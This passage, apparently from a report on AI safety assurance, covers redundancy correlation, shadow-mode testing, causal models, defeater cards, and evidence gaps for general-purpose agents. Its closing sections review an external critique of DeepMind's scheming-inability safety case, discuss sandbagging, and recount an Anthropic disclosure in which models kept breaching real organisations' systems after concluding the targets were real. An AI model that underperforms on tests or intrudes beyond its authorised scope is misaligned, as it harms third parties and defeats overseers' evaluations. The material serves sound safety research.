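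In this example, the correlation between the failures of any two sensors is only about 0.05, on a scale where 0 fits independent failures and 1 means that they always fail together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, show why such a low value matters. If two subsystems each fail with a small probability p, then

probability that both fail ≈ correlation × p + p²

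The first term dominates unless the correlation is about as small as p. In the most favourable scenario, directly proving that a car's perception is safer than a human driver's would take 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Using two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion.

Engineers also need a lot of data to prove that the correlation is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Joint failures reveal a harmful correlation, and they are as rare as failures of the system.

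Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between pairs of image-recognition networks. When the networks had the same training data, architecture and method of setting initial values, the correlation was 0.71 for handwritten letters and 0.73 for small photographs. When all three differed, it was still 0.58 and 0.65, and separate training data accounted for nearly all of the drop. Errors were less correlated, but still not independent, when the networks were given views of the same object from different directions. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ much more from each other. The experiments therefore don't refute the BMW example, but they are a good reason to ask for evidence of independence.

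BMW's redundancy argument also depends on monitoring. In the case of the vehicle sticking out of the next lane, Werling and colleagues assume that the car detects extreme weather and either prompts the driver to take over or carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car should then rarely encounter the blocked lane in weather that impairs all three sensors. If the monitor doesn't detect freezing drizzle, this protection is missing when the sensors are most likely to fail together.

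### Shadow mode and staged widening

Some of the missing data will only become available once cars are on the road. In shadow mode, a component processes live sensor data in a car driven by a person or an older system, but its output controls nothing. The makers of the pedestrian detector could run it this way in a thousand cars for a winter and collect images of freezing drizzle in roughly the proportion in which it occurs.

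These images have no labels, so engineers need to label a random sample as well as the moments when the driver brakes and the detector reports nobody. If they labeled only those moments to save work, they would never count a pedestrian whom the detector missed but who gave the driver no reason to brake. Shadow mode suits a detector because its output does not change the next image. It is less informative for a component that decides when to brake, because nobody sees how the encounter would have continued with that component in control.

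Staged widening goes further because the system actually controls the car. Developers start with a small part of the intended ODD, such as dry streets by day, and add rain and then night as results come in. Each stage provides evidence about its own conditions, but a year of good results in dry weather is weak evidence about rain. The first cars to drive in rain therefore do so with little evidence that they are safe in it.

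A staged release adds risk for pedestrians that shadow mode does not. Suppose the detector is allowed to miss one pedestrian in 1,000 but misses one in 200 in rain. The makers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss to support their claim, but they should expect 15 misses in that many. Even if they stop at the first miss, it will come after about 200 encounters on average. In shadow mode, a driver is watching the road and the detector's misses add no danger. In a staged release, the misses endanger pedestrians who never agreed to take part, while the benefits go mainly to the passengers and the manufacturer. A trained safety driver or a lower speed can reduce the danger. The safety argument should state how many encounters the makers will allow before they review the results, and what would make them stop.

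Werling and colleagues give three reasons to continue monitoring after release: engineers may have overlooked a hazardous scenario, real conditions may differ from their assumptions, and the automated cars may change the traffic. In their example, a team analyses every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock and shuts the system down in areas where incidents cluster unexpectedly. Werling and colleagues report that BMW's system is operating within expected norms, but give no figures. Minimal risk manoeuvres are an incomplete signal, because a car that fails to recognise a dangerous condition will not carry one out in response.

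### Causal models

Engineers could also try to calculate how a component will behave in an untested condition. A structural causal model describes each variable as a function of its direct causes and some random variation. In a model of the pedestrian detector, rainfall might determine the number of drops on the lens, the drops might reduce image contrast, and the contrast might affect the distance at which the detector finds a person. An engineer can set rainfall to an untested value and use the model to calculate the effect on that distance.

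Werling and colleagues build part of BMW's risk model in this way. Rain shortens the distance at which the sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so a model that treats these effects as independent can underestimate the risk. If late detection and a slippery road each occur in 10% of encounters, they coincide in 1% of encounters if they are independent, but in 10% if rain always causes both.

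The links in such a model need tests of their own. In another example with simulated data, Werling and colleagues compare two ways of finding out what affects detection distance. Varying all four factors together took 96 runs and showed that the angle of the other vehicle matters, an effect that varying one factor at a time missed in 100 runs. The one-at-a-time design had varied the angle only at low speed, where it makes no difference in the equation that generated the data. At high speed, the angle shortens the detection distance.

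World models extend the idea from a few variables to the whole scene. They are usually learned, and predict how the surroundings will change in response to a system's actions. A structural causal world model would add explicit causes and effects, which engineers could compare with what they know about rain or braking. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that even when predictions are accurate, errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can lead to unsafe decisions. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) gives world models a supporting role, in which they would check whether current evidence supports the premises of other safety mechanisms and, if it does not, make the system gather more information or hold back.

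A causal model cannot predict the effect of ice if it has no variable for ice. But the makers can use a causal model to divide an impractical test into practical ones. They could put the camera and windscreen in a climate chamber, measure how a film of ice changes the image, and apply the same change to ordinary street scenes. They would still have to assume that nothing else about a street in freezing drizzle affects the detector.

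A related method applies causal models to the safety argument itself. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds a network of probabilities with nodes such as data suitability, model robustness and test coverage. The network can show how doubt about one node affects confidence in the whole argument, provided there is evidence for the probabilities.

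### Recording the gap in the safety case

If a gap remains, the makers can write it into the safety case as a defeater, a reason to doubt one of its claims. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone "can safely fly in current wind conditions", with the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes".

Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, such as naming its source, its scope and the risk that remains after mitigation. They turned these into a standard card. For the pedestrian detector, a card might look like this:

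| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | "The detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand in rain", unless ice forms on the glass |
| Why? | No test image shows ice on the glass, and the argument assumes that the glass is clean |
| Who raised it? | A camera engineer and a safety reviewer |
| When does it arise? | In drizzle with air temperatures around freezing |
| Where? | In the camera and the detector, on all streets in the ODD |
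| How do the makers respond? | No automated driving below 3 °C when the windscreen is wet |
| What risk remains? | Ice may form in warmer air, or the moisture sensor may fail |
| Status | Open |

One of Gohar and colleagues' own cards challenges a drone safety argument that relies on redundancy, the idea that combining several sensors makes the detection of other aircraft more reliable. According to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors instead amplifies their shared errors, and the drone was late in taking evasive action in two of eight test flights. The proposed remedy prevents the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but it would not affect two other causes listed on the card, radar clutter and partly hidden objects. A reviewer can notice this gap quickly because the causes and the remedy are on the same page.

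The evidence for the cards is limited to two case studies by the team that designed them, one on the drone and one on a molecular program made of DNA. The team has left user studies for future work. Gohar and colleagues also found published defeaters so vague that they amounted to "unless it doesn't work". They warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author lists many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make an argument look robust.

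A card also does not protect a pedestrian in freezing drizzle, so whoever approves the car has to decide whether it may drive while the card is open. Before the makers change the card's status to "mitigated", they should at least test whether the temperature rule switches off automated driving before ice forms on the glass.

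## General-purpose models and agents without a fixed context

The pedestrian detector has only one task, so its makers could list the conditions it would work in, although they overlooked freezing drizzle. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, has no fixed task. Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant built on one. An engineer asks it to summarise a contract, and a nurse in the company's clinic asks it to translate dosage instructions. If the assistant can also call tools (other programs, such as a file search or an email client) and work through a task in many steps, it is an agent.

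Engineers coped with the huge number of possible camera images by sorting them into situations, but an agent's behaviour is harder to sort. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other takes away the unit that protects the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both in the class "reassignment", sample one, and might miss the dangerous one.

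### Stand-ins for the ODD

The company can still limit the assistant's context in other ways:

| Stand-in | What it limits | What engineers can test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The purposes for which staff may use the assistant | Whether the assistant declines requests outside the policy | How well it handles permitted requests |
| Deployment configuration | The model version, standing instructions, data sources and users | Whether the running system matches the written configuration | How it behaves after the model or its stored data change |
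| Permitted tools | The actions that the assistant can take | Whether software blocks every other tool | Whether a permitted action is right at that moment |

The list of tools is the easiest to test, because ordinary software outside the model can enforce it. If the assistant has no way to send email, no request will make it send one, and engineers can check this without knowing what staff will ask. But once the company allows email, the list does not help decide whether the assistant should send a particular email.

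A usage policy is much vaguer. It may rule out medical advice, but the nurse may not think translating dosage instructions counts. The detector's ODD similarly left open whether "rain" included freezing drizzle.

The configuration can change without the company's involvement. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a model that another firm maintains and may update without notice. After such an update, the company's test results would describe a model it no longer uses.

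Lee and colleagues sort the claims in AI safety cases partly by limits of this kind. A "constrained" claim holds only under stated conditions, for instance when authorised employees enter text from internal sources. A "capability-limited" claim relies on something the system cannot or will not do. One of their examples is that a system without external network access cannot leak sensitive data. That reasoning is sound as long as somebody has checked that the system has no such access. If software outside the model blocks an action, engineers can inspect the block.

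If the model has merely learned to refuse, engineers have to rely largely on its behaviour in tests. Lee and colleagues call this argument deductive in their summary. That overstates its strength, because their example relies on refusals "across tested scenarios". Those scenarios are a sample, so even if the model refuses every time, the zero-failure bound applies only to requests chosen in the same way.

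To develop their scheme, Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, most of them about safety cases for AI. The most common form was a conditional claim supported by empirical evidence. Many comparative claims held that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring in operation, so few of these arguments include a way to detect when use has moved outside the stated conditions.

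For robots and vehicles, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes writing the stated context into safety contracts between the general-purpose model and the rest of the system. A contract would list assumptions about sensor quality or the environment, and the component would report "unknown" when an assumption failed. According to the paper, such contracts document assumptions but guarantee nothing by themselves. Engineers would still have to test whether the component detects a failed assumption.

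### Context claims for a driving model that takes instructions

A system can also receive open-ended requests when its physical surroundings are fairly easy to describe. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions with explanations. A passenger might tell such a system to reverse, which is harmless in an empty car park but dangerous when somebody is standing behind the car.

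Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, build a GSN safety case for SimLingo. Its top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and two of the goals beneath it are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones. They describe four context nodes:

| Context node | What could support it |
|---|---|
| SimLingo runs in CARLA, a driving simulator | Inspection of the set-up |
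| It works in a closed loop, so its actions affect what it meets next | Inspection of the set-up |
| Its sensor is a camera | Inspection of the set-up |
| Vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly | A description of the random behaviour and, for use on real roads, a comparison with real traffic |

These four statements are context nodes, so they have no tests attached. The camera also appears in a goal, that SimLingo processes camera information properly, which does need evidence. The random behaviour of other road users matters most of the four, because it determines how difficult the tests are.

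Yu and colleagues report no new tests of SimLingo. For each goal at the bottom of the argument, they look for supporting evidence in the system's existing documents. They cite good results for driving systems of this type on the CARLA Leaderboard, which runs them on set routes in varied traffic and weather, but driving well on a set route is not evidence that a system will refuse a dangerous instruction.

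Yu and colleagues divide the goals about instructions using nine operational scenarios, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. These describe what the car is doing, but not the weather, the light or the wording of the instruction. Nine scenarios, each with safe and dangerous instructions, make 18 combinations. Engineers could claim a failure rate of at most 1% for each combination if it passed 299 independent trials without a failure, which would take 5,382 trials in total. A simulator makes that many trials practical, but somebody must choose the instructions, and before release there is no record of what passengers will ask for. Yu and colleagues plan to cover ambiguous and hostile instructions later.

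### Whether test conditions match an agent's use

Richard and colleagues examine this question for agents that support military commanders. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. Then they worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions:

| What established tests assume | Why it may fail for an agent |
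|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes | The agent generates new courses of action |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | The agent may gain tools after release |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour with no declared change |
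| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents exchange free text whose content no one specified |
| A person can understand the system and intervene | The agent may act faster than a person can follow |

It is easy to overlook the assumption that changes to a system will be declared. Richard and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent maintains a picture of the ships in an area and hands it over from one watch to the next. The picture mixes the agent's own inferences with observations, without marking which are which. The agent's behaviour may drift as these inferences accumulate, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. One remedy they discuss is to keep a frozen copy of the system as certified and regularly give it a sample of live inputs. If its answers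 diverge from those of the system in use, the old test results no longer describe the system in use.

Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) on the step from individual models to a combined system. Two models that each complied with under 3% of an attacker's requests produced unsafe outputs 43% of the time when the attacker used them together. Richard and colleagues caution that an attacker combined these models, rather than an organisation assembling agents for its own use.

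They considered borrowing the ODD from automated driving. Engineers can list weather, road classes and speeds in advance, but the conditions of a military operation are hard to list, partly because an opponent is trying to create ones that nobody listed. They suggested instead declaring a limited role for the agent, such as advising on plans, and sampling systematically from the situations that role covers. A situation missing from the declaration would not lower the coverage score, as with fog in the railway test set.

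Richard and colleagues conclude that published practice does not support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They consider narrower claims possible if the methods mature: that the agent works within a limited role, that testers can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final answer looks right, that software checks high-consequence actions before they happen, and that variation between runs stays within a measured range. Some evidence can come only from use, so they want the decision to deploy a system to stay under review, with set conditions for when evidence expires and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

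They inferred most of these weaknesses from the properties of agents and test methods, and ran no tests. They also had no access to classified programmes, which may have dealt with some of the weaknesses. The eight assumptions therefore show where an argument needs support, but not how often it would fail.

### From evaluation results to a deployment claim

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claims that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In outline, the argument is:

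1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running.
2. Results on test tasks show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm in this way.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside the company. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims for confidence that no credible doubt could overturn. They first read the case separately, then built their own model of the system, worked out how harm could arise, listed defeaters and wrote three counter-arguments. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand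 and could comment on a draft near the end.

The stated context was too vague to test. DeepMind's safety case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also leaves unclear whether "the model" includes tools, memory and guardrails. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in a deployment decision or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment.

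The reviewers also dispute the first premise, which rests on the idea that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cite two accidents, neither of which required stealth. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers, and a software error in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, and the reviewers set the threshold at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The Knight Capital loss falls below that threshold, so their objection depends on the CrowdStrike failure, which caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone.

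For the second premise, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They considered whether the tasks captured the ability in question, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the results carried over to deployment. For both stealth and situational awareness, they found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the ability in deployment.

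These verdicts are judgements. Barrett and colleagues did not assign probabilities because these would have been too subjective, and the two reviewers who did this part found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful. They praise DeepMind for setting out its argument and publishing its tests, and attribute the gaps to the state of the field. Even a sound result might not last, because situational awareness also makes a model more useful, so developers have reasons to increase it.

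### When a model recognises a test

The reviewers also pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests. This objection has no counterpart for the pedestrian detector. A model that can detect from its input that it is in a test may behave differently in the test than in use. The test itself would then cause a shift between the inputs in testing and those in use, and more tests of the same kind would not remove it.

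Suppose, as an invented example, that a model without a dangerous ability fails a test for it 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails 10% of the time. Starting from even odds, a failed test raises the probability that the ability is absent to about 90%. If a model with the ability often recognises the test and holds back, so that it fails 60% of the time, a failed test raises that probability to only about 61%.

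A mistaken belief about being in a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that three of its models breached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The prompt had told each model that it was in a simulation. Six runs were involved, and the models' written reasoning shows what they concluded:

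| Model | Runs | Conclusion about the target | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Eventually, that it was real | Continued in all four |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | At first simulated, later real | Stopped |

In five of the six runs, the model eventually recognised that the target was real, but it stopped in only one of them. Mythos 5 took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. Anthropic found the six runs by searching 141,006 runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet, so these counts do not give a general rate of test recognition. Anthropic also warns that this was not a controlled comparison of the three models.

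The false assumption was that the test machines had no internet access. The prompt stated this as a fact, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left the machines online. Neither company knew until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, although the earliest incident was in April. According to Anthropic, carefully validating every route to the internet before the evaluations would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, so nobody had checked the assumption thoroughly. Engineers could have tested it with ordinary tools before the first run, unlike the effect of freezing drizzle on a neural network.

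Anthropic also says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked this behaviour. The evaluations ran without those safeguards, and Anthropic cites no test of this claim in the account. Engineers could test it by repeating the six runs in a sealed environment with the safeguards on.
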